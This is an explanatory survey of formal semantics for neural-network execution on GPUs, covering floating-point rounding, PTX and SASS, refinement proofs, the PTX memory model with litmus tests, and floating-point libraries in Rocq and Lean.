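# Formal semantics of GPUs, AI accelerators and floating-point arithmetic for neural network execution

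## What a formal semantics is, and the layers a neural network passes through

A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of every behaviour that a program or machine may show, precise enough to use in proofs. Computer scientists write such definitions for programming languages, processors and number formats, and use them to prove that a program meets its specification on every input. Many check their proofs with a proof assistant, software such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle that verifies each step. For neural networks, the machines are graphics processing units (GPUs) and other accelerator chips, and the numbers are usually floating-point numbers, which approximate real numbers with a fixed number of bits.

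Most developers rely on testing instead, which can miss many errors. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the five highest-ranked entries in a public competition for fast GPU kernels (programs that run across many GPU threads). The task was QR factorization, which splits a matrix into an orthogonal factor and a triangular one. All five entries had passed every accuracy test in the competition. The audit ran them on 1,050 test cases from the organizers' generator and checked the results with the organizers' checker. The winner failed 155 cases and each of the others failed at least three, while the baseline that calls NVIDIA's routine passed them all. Unlike a finite set of tests, a proved error bound covers every input that satisfies its assumptions.

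A theorem about a network's mathematical function may not hold for the bits that a GPU returns. Most such theorems treat the network as a function on real numbers, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that rounding can invalidate them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows how serious this problem can be, using a program by Tobler and colleagues that certifies robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a given image. Tobler and colleagues had formally verified their certifier, and it computes in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors itself.

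Murray took their network for handwritten digits, added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and gave the output layer a bias that cancels the addition. In real arithmetic almost nothing changes, and the certifier still approves 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large constant makes rounding errors about a million times larger. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classifies differently. Using the same method, he refuted 204 certificates on a network for clothing images and 370 on one for small colour photographs. His search is incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher.

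On the original networks, the same search found no counterexample at the usual radii. Counterexamples existed only at radii between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice, so real-arithmetic proofs still have some value. But the certifier gives nearly the same verdicts for the original network and the sabotaged one, because they differ in the size of their rounding errors, which its model does not include.

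*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-valued function f(x; θ), where θ stands for the weights, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed network r(x; θ, E). The environment E includes the number format, hardware, order of operations and any randomness in scheduling. If the order varies from run to run, r(x; θ, E) is a set of possible outputs, and a safety property has to hold for every member of that set.

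### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

A binary floating-point number has the form ±m × 2ᵉ. The significand m has a fixed precision of p bits, and the exponent e sets the scale. In the common 32-bit format, float32, p is 24, although the format stores only 23 of those bits because the leading bit of an ordinary number is always 1. The exact result of an operation rarely fits into 24 bits, so the machine rounds it to the nearest number that does. If two are equally near, the default rule picks the one whose last significand bit is 0 ("ties to even"). The relative error of one such rounding is at most the unit roundoff u = 2⁻ᵖ, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in float32, and numerical analysts therefore write a rounded operation as

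fl(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

The formula holds only in the middle of the range. Results that are too large become infinity. Nonzero numbers closer to zero than 2⁻¹²⁶ in float32 are called subnormal. Their significands lose leading bits and they are evenly spaced, so the error there has an absolute bound but no relative one. With subnormals, a − b is zero only if a equals b. Some systems flush subnormal results to zero instead, so a program can check that a and b differ, divide by a − b, and still divide by zero. Dividing zero by zero, or infinity by infinity, gives NaN ("not a number"), which does not equal itself, so a specification that requires equal outputs needs a separate rule for it.

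Rounding also makes addition depend on order. Take 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. From there upwards, neighbouring float32 numbers lie 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 falls exactly halfway between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. The tie goes to 2²⁴, whose last significand bit is 0. Hence

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

The one rounding in the first line has a relative error just below u, as the formula requires, yet the final answer is completely wrong. Matrix multiplication consists of long sums, and a long sum has no definite float32 value until the order of its additions is fixed, so that order is part of the program's meaning. An attacker can exploit this. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the additions in a particular deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

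### One matrix multiplication, layer by layer

Suppose a network contains the step Y = XW, with X the activations and W a matrix of weights. On an NVIDIA GPU it passes through these layers before anything happens in silicon:

```
network graph      Y = XW
      |            a framework or library selects a kernel
kernel language    CUDA C++, Triton
      |            GPU compiler
PTX                NVIDIA's documented virtual instruction set
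      |            the assembler ptxas, or the driver at run time
SASS               native machine code for one GPU generation
      |            the chip executes the instructions
hardware           caches, arithmetic units, tensor cores
```

In the network graph, the step is a single operator. A semantics has to specify the shapes and number formats of the matrices and which results count as correct. It could require each entry of Y to be the exact real sum of products, a float32 sum in a stated order, or any value within a stated error of the exact sum. A kernel may satisfy the third specification while violating the other two.

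The kernel language divides the work among threads, as NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes. Launching a kernel starts many threads, often millions, all running the same code on different data. Groups of 32 threads form a warp. Several warps form a thread block, called a cooperative thread array (CTA) in PTX. The threads in a block run on one processor of the GPU and exchange data through fast on-chip shared memory. All threads can also access the larger global memory. NVIDIA does not guarantee the order in which CTAs run, and threads of one warp may take different branches, so a semantics at this layer must define the result for every permitted schedule. CUDA also has a tile model, in which the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of data and the compiler assigns them to threads. A semantics for tile kernels has to leave that assignment open or model the compiler's choice.

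The next layer is PTX, an instruction set architecture (ISA) for a processor that nobody builds. An ISA defines what each machine instruction does, independent of how a chip carries it out. Compilers target PTX so that one program can run on many GPU generations, including later ones, as NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains. For example, if R maps register names to values, a bit-level semantics defines `add.f32 d, a, b` as turning R into a new map that agrees with R everywhere except at d, where the value is the rounded sum fl(R(a) + R(b)). *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) instead defines the value at d as the exact real sum, without rounding. Both definitions are precise, but they support different theorems.

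*LARK* (2026), a system for checking GPU kernels in Lean, needs a machine model that covers memory, faults and concurrency, which are harder to model than registers. For example, in one of the matrix kernels that Koska and colleagues wrote in PTX, a single warp computes a 16 × 8 tile of the output. In each round, asynchronous copy units, which work outside the thread's own instruction order, bring slices of the two input matrices from global into shared memory. The threads wait for the copies and meet at a barrier. Then one instruction sends the slices to a tensor core, a hardware unit that multiplies small matrices and adds the result to an accumulator. If the threads read shared memory before the copies have finished, the product may be wrong even though every multiplication is right. A semantics also cannot assume that a load returns the newest value. According to NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread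 Execution ISA Version 9.0*, a default load can return stale data from a nearby cache after another thread has stored something new. The PTX memory consistency model defines which values are possible.

The assembler ptxas then translates PTX into SASS. NVIDIA's manual calls ptxas an optimizing compiler, so the SASS can differ substantially from the PTX. *CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one recent GPU generation, an asynchronous copy becomes a sequence of fence, copy and barrier instructions, and one tensor-core instruction names four operands but accesses 164 registers. A semantics for SASS must account for the 160 registers that the instruction does not name. NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* (2026) includes an instruction set reference, but according to Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, the descriptions are brief and outsiders worked out encodings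 by reverse engineering. The driver can also translate PTX when the program starts, so a proof about one SASS binary may not apply to the binary that a user's machine runs.

At the lowest layer, a semantics describes the circuit and how its state changes from one clock cycle to the next. Outsiders cannot see most of this detail. Even for the tensor core's arithmetic, *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* quotes NVIDIA documentation that leaves the accumulation order, rounding and treatment of subnormal inputs unspecified, and *MMA-Sim* (2025) describes most matrix units as black boxes.

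### Refinement and the trusted base

Researchers connect layers by proving refinement, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. If B(P) is the set of behaviours that the semantics of a program P permits, then machine code M refines P when B(M) ⊆ B(P). Refinement is useful because anything proved about all behaviours of P also holds for all behaviours of M. Koska and colleagues give the reason in a footnote, which is that whatever holds for every member of a set also holds for every member of its subsets.

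The three numbers from above make a small two-layer example. Let P be a kernel that adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in float32, with a semantics that permits any order. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1. Let M be machine code that always adds them in the order given, so that it always returns 0. Let the specification S require an output between 0 and 1. One proof shows that P refines S, another that M refines P, and together they give

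B(M) = {0} ⊆ B(P) = {0, 1} ⊆ S.

Neither proof had to include the other's details, which is why people build long chains this way. However, the method can fail to verify correct machine code. If S required exactly 1, the upper proof would fail even if the machine code happened to use a favourable order and always returned 1. A looser model of P makes the lower proof easier and the upper one harder.

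If nobody has proved the lower step, because M came out of an assembler without a public semantics, we have only the conditional theorem that M satisfies S if M refines P. If a bug makes the assembler drop the last addition, M returns 2²⁴, far outside the specification. The theorem is still true, but its premise is false, so it does not guarantee that M satisfies S. The Lean proofs of Koska and colleagues are conditional in the same way when applied to a real GPU. They assume that ptxas and the hardware implement PTX correctly, and that the kernel contains no undefined behaviour, meaning an operation for which the PTX specification guarantees nothing.

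A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes without proving. This includes the proof assistant's small checking core (the proof checker), any axioms, the specification and the hand-written model of the machine. In *LARK*, human experts fix and check the machine model, the instruction semantics and the translator in advance, so that no AI agent can alter them while writing a proof. The trusted base can also include ordinary software. Murray proved his theory of rounding errors in Rocq, but the certifier he ran is a separate, unproved Python program. An end-to-end proof is a single theorem that links a property of a program to the behaviour of the machine running it, with every layer in between proved. Even an end-to-end proof has a trusted base, because it still assumes that the lowest-level description of the chip is correct.

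If B(M) contains only completed runs, a program that never finishes has no behaviours and therefore refines every specification, so a useful result also needs an argument that the program terminates. Real-arithmetic models create a different problem because they ignore rounding. For the three-number kernel, such a model permits only the output 1, while a correctly working chip may return 0. The inclusion then fails although neither the assembler nor the hardware has a bug. Koska and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that a kernel computes the right formula and leave its numerical accuracy to future work.

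### Memory, arithmetic and conformance

Any claim about a running neural network depends on three questions: which values memory may return when many threads share it; what the arithmetic computes, including rounding and the order of operations; and whether the chip conforms to the accounts of memory and arithmetic. A project can answer one thoroughly while assuming answers to the others. Koska and colleagues treat memory in detail. Murray treats arithmetic in much more depth than they do, but his model has no caches or competing threads. Both assume that the chip conforms. Checking this assumption requires either a proof about the circuit, such as the proof that the GPU design Mangrove follows its instruction set, or evidence from testing the silicon.

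## The PTX memory model: which values a GPU load may return

GPUs do not provide sequential consistency, the simplest model of shared memory, in which all threads' accesses happen in one global order and each load returns the latest value stored before it. This is because caches can hold old values and both the chip and the compiler may reorder accesses. A weak behaviour is a result that no single global order can explain.

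### Litmus tests on deployed GPUs

Before NVIDIA adopted a formal model, outsiders had to find out by experiment which values a load could return. In *GPU concurrency*, Alglave, Batty and colleagues (2015) used litmus tests, which are programs of a few instructions that each check for one weak behaviour. They tested six NVIDIA and two AMD chips dating from 2008 to 2014, and all but the oldest showed weak behaviours.

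In one test, a thread stores 1 into a location x that starts at 0, while another thread in the same CTA loads x twice. On one NVIDIA chip, the GTX 540m, the second thread read the new value 1 and then the old value 0 in 11,642 of 100,000 runs. This happened between 8,879 and 9,787 times on three other NVIDIA chips, but never on the newest NVIDIA chip tested or on either AMD chip.

These numbers depended on how hard the tests stressed the chip. On NVIDIA hardware, weak behaviours appeared only when the tests used extra techniques, such as having other threads flood the memory system with requests. On the GTX Titan, the most effective combination of techniques raised one test from 0 to 6,673 weak results per 100,000 runs. A kernel can therefore pass many ordinary tests and still contain a bug caused by weak behaviour.

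One such bug appeared in the textbook *CUDA by Example*. The book's lock relies on the atomic operations that acquire and release it to keep the surrounding loads and stores in order. When Alglave and colleagues reduced the lock to a litmus test, a thread that had just acquired it read stale data in 512 of 100,000 runs on the GTX Titan. The book uses the lock to add up the partial sums of a dot product, so a stale read gives a wrong sum. NVIDIA then published an erratum that adds fences, instructions that keep earlier accesses from being reordered with later ones.

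NVIDIA's manual was also wrong that programmers could use accesses marked `volatile` to enforce sequential consistency in shared memory. With these accesses, the GTX 540m still violated sequential consistency 6,301 times in 100,000 runs. On the Tesla C2075, even the strongest fence did not reliably order loads that went through the L1 cache, as the compiler's loads did by default.

Alglave and colleagues then proposed a model based on SPARC's Relaxed Memory Order (RMO), which lets a processor reorder accesses to different addresses unless a fence or a dependency separates them. Their model represents each candidate run as a graph whose nodes are loads and stores and whose arrows are ordering constraints. If the arrows form a cycle, the run cannot happen. For GPUs, the model applies this check separately within a CTA, within a GPU and across the whole system, and counts only the fences that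 are strong enough for each level.

They ran 10,930 generated tests 100,000 times each on the NVIDIA chips, and the model allowed every result they saw. An earlier model by Sorensen and colleagues, based on NVIDIA's documentation and conversations with its staff, forbade a result that the GTX Titan produced 586 times in 100,000 runs. The newer model, however, leaves out atomic instructions and covers only loads from the L2 cache, because testing had revealed no way to restore order among L1 loads on the C2075.

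### Events, relations and axioms

NVIDIA adopted its own formal model with PTX 6.0 and the Volta generation of GPUs. *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (Lustig, Sahasrabuddhe and Giroux, 2019) turned the English rules into axioms that do not describe caches. The axioms apply to candidate executions, each of which assigns to every load the store it reads from. A load may return any value it receives in a candidate execution that satisfies all the axioms.

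A candidate execution consists of events, which are reads, writes and fences, and of relations between them:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| program order | X comes before Y in the same thread |
| reads-from | the read R returns the value that the write W stored |
| coherence order | the write W comes before the write W′ to the same location |
| synchronizes-with | a release in one thread passes its earlier writes on to an acquire in another |
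| causality order | X must be visible to Y, through a chain of program order and synchronization |

The program determines the first relation, and the candidate execution supplies the second and third. Coherence order is only partial in PTX, because two writes in a data race (conflicting accesses with no synchronization ordering them) may be unordered. Many programming languages leave the behavior of programs with data races undefined. PTX does not require programs to be race-free, and according to *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model*, this is why PTX's rules are fundamentally different and more complicated.

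Synchronization also has a scope, which is the set of threads it covers. The scope can be one CTA (`.cta`), one GPU (`.gpu`) or the whole system (`.sys`), and synchronizing over a wider scope can take longer. An ordinary load or store is "weak" and has no scope, while a "strong" one has a label such as `relaxed`, `acquire` or `release`. Two operations in different threads are morally strong relative to each other if both are strong and each one's scope includes the other's thread. Operations in the same thread can be morally strong without scopes. In either case, if both operations access memory, they must access exactly the same bytes.

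NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA v8.0* shows the effect with a counter that starts at 0. If two threads each add 1 atomically with scope `.sys`, the result is always 2. If the threads are in different CTAs and one of them uses scope `.cta`, the two additions are not morally strong relative to each other, and the result may be 1 because one addition can overwrite the other.

The six axioms are as follows.

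- Coherence: if one write precedes another to the same location in causality order, it also precedes it in coherence order.
- Fence-SC: the strongest fences, written `fence.sc`, have an order of their own, which may not contradict causality order.
- Atomicity: no morally strong write may come between the read and the write of an atomic operation.
- Sequential consistency per location: among morally strong accesses to one location, the values read may not contradict program order.
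- Causality: a read may not return a value from a write that follows it in causality order. It also may not return a value that an earlier write in causality order has already replaced.
- No thin air: values may not justify themselves in a circle.

The axiom of sequential consistency per location forbids the result that the GTX 540m produced 11,642 times if the accesses are morally strong. The axiom does not apply if the two threads use ordinary loads and stores.

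### Message passing, step by step

Most synchronization on a GPU follows one pattern, in which a thread writes some data and then sets a flag to announce that the data is ready:

```
data and flag both start at 0

Thread 1                     Thread 2
W1: store 1 to data          R1: load flag into a
W2: store 1 to flag          R2: load data into b
```

In a matrix kernel, `data` could be part of a partial sum that another CTA needs. The memory model determines whether thread 2 can read the new flag but the old value of `data`, so that a = 1 and b = 0.

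Suppose first that the flag accesses are `relaxed`, which makes them strong but not synchronizing. In the candidate execution with a = 1 and b = 0, R1 reads from W2, and R2 reads the initial 0. Program order puts W1 before W2 and R1 before R2, but nothing links the two threads in causality order. W1 therefore does not precede R2 in causality order, so no axiom fails and the model allows R2 to return the stale 0.

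Now let W2 be a `release` store and R1 an `acquire` load, both with scope `.gpu`. When R1 reads from W2, the two synchronize, and causality order contains the chain

W1 → W2 → R1 → R2.

W1 replaced the initial 0 and now precedes R2 in causality order, so the Causality axiom forbids R2 from returning 0. So b must be 1 whenever a is 1. If a is 0, thread 2 read the flag too early, and b may be 0 or 1.

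Finally, suppose `release` and `acquire` remain but both scopes are narrowed to `.cta`. If the threads are in the same CTA, the argument still works. If they are in different CTAs, neither scope includes the other thread. R1 may still return 1, but W2 and R1 are not morally strong and do not synchronize, so the chain breaks between them and b may be 0 again. The same happens if only one of the scopes is too narrow.

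In PTX, this last program is still defined, and a stale value is one of its possible results. The rules for CUDA C++ are stricter. NVIDIA's *Memory model* classifies a similar program, in which the flag store has block scope and the reader is in another block, as having a data race and therefore undefined behaviour. A proof about the C++ program would have to rule out the race, whereas a proof about the PTX could calculate its effects.

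Release and acquire do not guarantee sequential consistency. Suppose thread 1 stores 1 to x and then loads y, while thread 2 stores 1 to y and then loads x. Even with an acquire-release fence between the two accesses in each thread, both loads may return 0. If both threads use `fence.sc` instead, one fence must come first in the Fence-SC order. That fence synchronizes with the later one, so the load after the later fence must return 1.

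### From C++ to PTX, in Alloy and Coq

Compilers need a correct way to translate C++ synchronization into PTX. Lustig and colleagues wrote down a C++ memory model with scopes and a fixed translation for each operation. For loads it is:

| C++ | PTX |
|---|---|
| ordinary load | `ld.weak` |
| relaxed atomic load | `ld.relaxed` with the same scope |
| acquire atomic load | `ld.acquire` with the same scope |
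| sequentially consistent atomic load | `fence.sc`, then `ld.acquire`, both with the same scope |

The translation T(P) of a C++ program P is correct if it refines P, meaning B(T(P)) ⊆ B(P), where the PTX model determines B(T(P)) and the C++ model determines B(P).

The team first looked for counterexamples with Alloy, a tool that checks every execution up to a chosen size. Alloy can find mistakes in the definitions quickly, but it misses any counterexample above that size. To prove the result for programs of any size, the team wrote a compiler from Alloy to Coq (now Rocq), so that both tools used the same definitions, and completed the proofs by hand. NVIDIA's *Atomics Application Binary Interface*, which specifies how compilers should translate atomic operations, cites this proof as its justification.

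The theorem relates two models and does not cover any chip. Lustig and colleagues list testing on real hardware as a separate step in their slides. Hardware needs its own proof, such as the proof that Mangrove keeps race-free programs consistent.

The theorem covers only the translation table, but real compilers also move and delete instructions, and the assembler ptxas may exploit undefined behaviour when it optimizes. Alglave and colleagues found that the CUDA 5.5 compiler swapped two `volatile` loads from the same address. The theorem also gives no information about a program with data races if C++ allows that program to do anything, because the inclusion then holds whatever the PTX does.

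### Several paths to the same memory

The 2019 model assumes that all accesses to a location go through the same hierarchy of caches. *Mixed-Proxy Extensions for the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (Lustig, Cooksey and Giroux, 2022) explains why this is not true of NVIDIA's GPUs. Each processor on the GPU has an L1 cache, a texture cache and a constant cache, and the hardware does not keep them consistent. The L1 cache may label its contents by virtual address and the texture cache by coordinates, whereas the L2 cache below them uses physical addresses. If a program accesses the same memory through two of a processor's caches, neither cache can detect the other's copy.

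As a result, even a single thread can fail to read its own write:

```
p and c are two addresses of the same memory

store 42 through p          goes through the L1 cache
ordinary fence
load through c              goes through the constant cache
```

The load may return the old value, either because the constant cache still holds an outdated copy or because the store is still in the L1 cache when the load reaches L2. The fence does not prevent this because it was designed for ordinary accesses and does not synchronize the path through the constant cache.

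NVIDIA considered three alternatives to a new kind of fence. It could have left such programs undefined, as it had done for years with texture and constant memory. But tensor cores and asynchronous copies, which have become central to machine learning, can also use special paths, so programmers need to know what these operations guarantee. Making all the caches consistent would have required more chip area, more power and considerable design work. Extending the existing fences to every path would have slowed every program that uses those fences, including programs that never use the special paths.

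PTX 7.5 gives each memory operation an abstract label, called a proxy, for the path it takes. Ordinary accesses use the generic proxy, but accesses to the same memory through two different virtual addresses count as using different proxies. The old rules still apply within the generic proxy. They also apply within any other proxy if both accesses come from the same CTA. Otherwise, the program needs a proxy fence, which pushes earlier accesses down to the point where the two paths meet and removes outdated copies along the way.

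In the revised formal model, program order alone no longer guarantees that a thread's load sees its own earlier store to the same memory. Base causality order, the chain of program order and synchronization, now counts towards the Causality axiom only if the proxies match or the right proxy fence lies on the chain. To be morally strong, two operations must also use the same proxy.

The position of the fence matters too. Suppose a thread in one CTA writes data and releases a flag, and a thread in another CTA acquires the flag and reads the data through its constant cache. The proxy fence must come after the acquire, in the reader's CTA. A fence in the writer's CTA would not affect the reader, because a CTA cannot clear the special caches of a different processor.

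PTX 7.5 provided only one such fence, for two virtual addresses of the same memory, but more have followed. The documentation of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, describes fences between the generic proxy and the proxy for tensor maps. Tensor maps describe the layout of arrays for bulk copies. *Notes from GTC'25* (shreyansh26, 2025), which covers an NVIDIA talk, mentions an async proxy fence that orders asynchronous operations before later ordinary loads and stores. A proof about a modern matrix kernel may need rules for all the proxies the kernel uses, so it cannot rely on the 2019 axioms alone.

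NVIDIA checked the extension by generating litmus tests from an Alloy model, but the running time grew so quickly that six instructions per test was the practical limit. *Automating C++ Execution Exploration to Solve the Out-of-thin-air Problem* (Cooksey, 2022) also used Coq to verify the extension against the original model, which is again a comparison between two models.

### Values out of thin air

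The sixth axiom has turned out to be the hardest to make precise. Here are two programs, in which x and y start at 0:

```
Program A
Thread 1: a = y; x = 1
Thread 2: b = x; y = 1

Program B
Thread 1: a = y; if a = 1 then x = 1
Thread 2: b = x; if b = 1 then y = 1
```

In program A, the outcome a = b = 1 is reasonable. The store in each thread does not depend on the load before it, so the chip or compiler may do the store first. Alglave and colleagues saw this kind of result on the GTX Titan in up to 2,247 of 100,000 runs. In program B, the same outcome would be absurd, because each thread writes 1 only if it has read 1 from the other, so each write would have to cause the other.

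But the two executions contain the same reads and writes, with the same values and the same reads-from relation, so an axiom defined only in terms of these cannot forbid one execution and allow the other. The definition must also include which stores depend on which loads.

The obvious approach is to read the dependencies off the program text. A store then depends on a load if the loaded value helps to calculate the stored value or its address, or decides a branch that leads to the store. The 2015 model uses this syntactic definition and forbids cycles of dependencies and reads-from. But suppose that thread 1 contains

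```
a = y; if a = 1 then x = 1 else x = 1
```

and thread 2 has the same code with x and y swapped and b in place of a. Syntactically the stores depend on the loads. A compiler will notice that both branches do the same thing and replace them with x = 1, which turns the program into program A. The outcome a = b = 1 is now possible, although the syntactic rule forbids it for the source program.

This also happens in practice. In some tests, Alglave and colleagues tried to create a dependency by XORing a loaded value with itself, which always gives 0, and adding the result to an address. ptxas detected that the result was always 0 and deleted the dependency. They had to switch to an operation whose result was 0 only because of the values other threads stored, which ptxas did not analyse.

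The axiom therefore needs semantic dependencies, in which a store depends on a load only if a different loaded value could change what the thread stores. Finding them requires comparing what a thread would do for different loaded values, but an axiomatic model checks each execution separately. According to Cooksey, it was impossible until recently to specify such programs properly, because every definition either forbade optimizations that compilers use or allowed nonsensical results that never occur. In his thesis, he develops a C++ model that calculates which dependencies a compiler must preserve, and a tool that applies the model to litmus tests.

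NVIDIA's PTX manual forbids speculation that becomes "self-satisfying through chains of instruction dependencies and inter-thread communication". In its example, one thread copies x to y and another copies y to x, and both variables must stay 0. The rule does not specify which dependencies count, however, and Lustig and colleagues described the problem as still open in 2019.

Tile IR, the instruction set behind CUDA's tile model, has no formal axiom forbidding out-of-thin-air values. NVIDIA's *Memory Model* says that stating one without preventing useful compiler optimizations is impractical, and promises only informally that such values will not appear. Tile IR also ignores program dependencies when it orders memory accesses, so a programmer who wants one access to wait for another must connect them with a token, an abstract value that exists only for the compiler. Without a token, even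 two accesses to the same location in a single thread can form a data race, which is undefined behaviour in Tile IR.

NVIDIA intends the Tile IR model to be strictly weaker than the PTX model, meaning it allows more results. If that is so, a property proved for every execution that the Tile IR axioms allow also holds after translation to PTX. However, some true properties cannot be proved from those axioms alone. For example, when the two copying threads use properly scoped atomic accesses, the formal rules do not rule out x and y ending up as 42.

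### Tools that use the model, and what it leaves out

The tool Dartagnan checks GPU programs against a memory model. Heljanko (2025) lists PTX 6.0, PTX 7.5 and Vulkan, a graphics and compute interface, among the formal GPU models available for such analysis. Dartagnan unrolls the program's loops a limited number of times and builds a logical formula that has a solution only if some execution allowed by the memory model violates the programmer's assertion. If there is no solution, the assertion holds for the unrolled program, but runs with more loop iterations may still violate it. GPUMC checks programs against a scoped C++ model instead, so its results apply to PTX only if the translation to PTX is correct for that version of the C++ model.

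Such tools have to add a semantics for ordinary instructions, because the memory model has none. The model starts from a list of reads and writes and does not determine which branch a thread takes or what value it computes and stores. The Lean proofs of Koska and colleagues, which build on the PTX memory model, also have to define such a semantics.

The model also excludes texture and surface accesses, according to the version of the PTX manual that Lustig and colleagues cited in 2022. The texture path includes loads marked as non-coherent, which compilers can use for data that a kernel only reads, such as a network's weights. These loads are safe as long as nothing changes the data while the kernel runs, but a proof about the kernel cannot derive that from the axioms and has to show it separately or assume it.

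## Floating-point arithmetic in proof assistants: Flocq, FloatLib and FLoPS

The PTX memory model determines which values a load may return, but not the result of adding them. Most proofs about floating-point arithmetic start from IEEE 754, the international standard for it. The standard is written in English, so researchers have had to translate it into definitions that a proof assistant can use.

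### What IEEE 754 fixes and leaves open

IEEE 754 specifies the bit layout of each format. A float32 number has one sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 stored significand bits. An exponent field of all zeros marks zeros and subnormal numbers, and one of all ones marks infinities and NaNs. Because the sign has its own bit, there are two zeros. They compare as equal, but 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞.

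The standard also requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root and the fused multiply-add, which computes ab + c in one operation. The machine must return the same value as rounding the exact result once. The program can choose to round to nearest, down, up or towards zero. This choice also affects overflow. A result above the largest finite float32 number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, becomes that number when rounding down and infinity when rounding up.

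Two machines that follow the standard therefore return the same number for a single addition in the same format and rounding mode. However, The Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers* notes that NaN has many bit patterns and that platforms differ in which one they return when a program adds two NaNs. IEEE 754 also does not fix the order of additions in a long sum, so it allows both answers, 0 and 1, to the three-number sum from the first section.

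The standard also does not require exact rounding for most elementary functions, such as exponentials and sines. Processors usually provide only the basic operations (Melquiond, 2015, *Formal verification of a floating-point elementary function*), so software has to approximate the exponential. A 1980 method by Cody and Waite reduces the argument to a number between −0.35 and 0.35 and then evaluates a ratio of polynomials. Another library may use a different method and return different last bits. Neural networks use exponentials in softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, so the standard does not determine the output of a softmax layer even when the order of every sum is known.

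### Flocq: rounding as a choice between integers

Some of the first formal work on floating-point arithmetic was done for hardware makers. In the 1990s John Harrison, who worked at Intel, formalized floating-point arithmetic in the proof assistant HOL Light and verified algorithms such as one for the exponential function. Researchers then developed several Coq libraries for different purposes, which Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond unified in *Flocq* (2011).

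Flocq describes a number format with a radix β, which is 2 for binary formats, and a function φ from integers to integers. For a nonzero real number x, let e be the integer for which

βᵉ⁻¹ ≤ |x| < βᵉ.

The function gives the exponent c(x) = φ(e) of the spacing between neighbouring numbers of that size. The format contains x exactly when x · β^(−c(x)) is an integer. Different choices of φ give different formats:

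| Format | φ(e) |
|---|---|
| fixed point | e_min |
| p bits of precision, unlimited range | e − p |
| p bits of precision, with subnormals | max(e − p, e_min) |

For float32, p is 24 and e_min is −149. A number between 2⁻¹⁴⁰ and 2⁻¹³⁹ has e = −139, so e − p is −163. The maximum of e − p and e_min is then −149, which leaves 10 of the 24 bits of precision.

Rounding scales x until the spacing is 1, picks an integer and scales back:

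R(x) = rnd(x · β^(−c(x))) · β^(c(x)).

The function rnd returns the nearest integer for ordinary rounding, the floor for rounding down and the ceiling for rounding up. For x = 2²⁴ + 1 in float32, e is 25 and c(x) is 1. The scaled value is 2²³ + ½, halfway between two integers, and rnd returns the even one, 2²³. Scaling back gives 2²⁴, which is why the 1 disappeared in the earlier example.

This construction makes the basic error theorem short. Write ulp(x), for "unit in the last place", for the spacing β^(c(x)). When R rounds to nearest,

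|R(x) − x| ≤ ½ ulp(x)

for every real x, because the nearest integer is at most ½ away and scaling back multiplies that distance by the spacing. The definition needs a special case at zero, which has no e. In CertiKOS's *Module Fcore_ulp*, a file from Flocq's source code, ulp(0) is the smallest spacing of the format, or 0 if the format has no smallest spacing.

The familiar relative bound follows only for normal numbers. There the spacing is 2ᵉ⁻ᵖ and |x| is at least 2ᵉ⁻¹, so the relative error is at most 2⁻ᵖ, the unit roundoff. Below that range, the relative error can reach 100%. *Computing a correct and tight rounding error bound using rounding-to-nearest* gives a bound for both ranges,

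|R(x) − x| ≤ 2⁻ᵖ |R(x)| + 2^(e_min − 1).

A program that evaluates the right-hand side in floating-point arithmetic also makes rounding errors. The paper proves that the computed value is still a safe bound if the program doubles the constant to 2^(e_min).

Another limitation of the half-unit theorem is that its grid has no largest number. R rounds 10¹⁰⁰ to 24 significant bits, although no float32 number is that large. Applying the theorem to a machine operation therefore also requires a proof that the result did not overflow.

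### Lean's built-in floats

Many recent proofs about GPU kernels use Lean, where this kind of mathematics was formalized later. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched the roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and found 13 about the accuracy or convergence of numerical methods. FloatSpec, a project of the Beneficial AI Foundation, is porting Flocq's theory to Lean.

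Lean is also a programming language, and its programs have long been able to use the processor's floating-point instructions, but users could prove very little about the results. An earlier version of The Lean Language Reference explains that floats had an opaque type, meaning that Lean's logic contained no definition of them. The proof checker could not calculate 0.1 + 0.2 or reason about it without extra axioms. A definition is risky because platforms differ. If Lean's logic had fixed one bit pattern for the sum of two NaNs and a processor had returned another, a compiled program's output could have contradicted a theorem.

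*Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that the release gave both the 64-bit and 32-bit float types a logical model. A float is now a bit pattern with one permitted NaN. The model's operations unpack the bits into a sign, significand and exponent, or into a zero, infinity or NaN, then calculate, round and pack the result back into bits. The proof checker can carry out these steps, so it accepts a proof that 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3.

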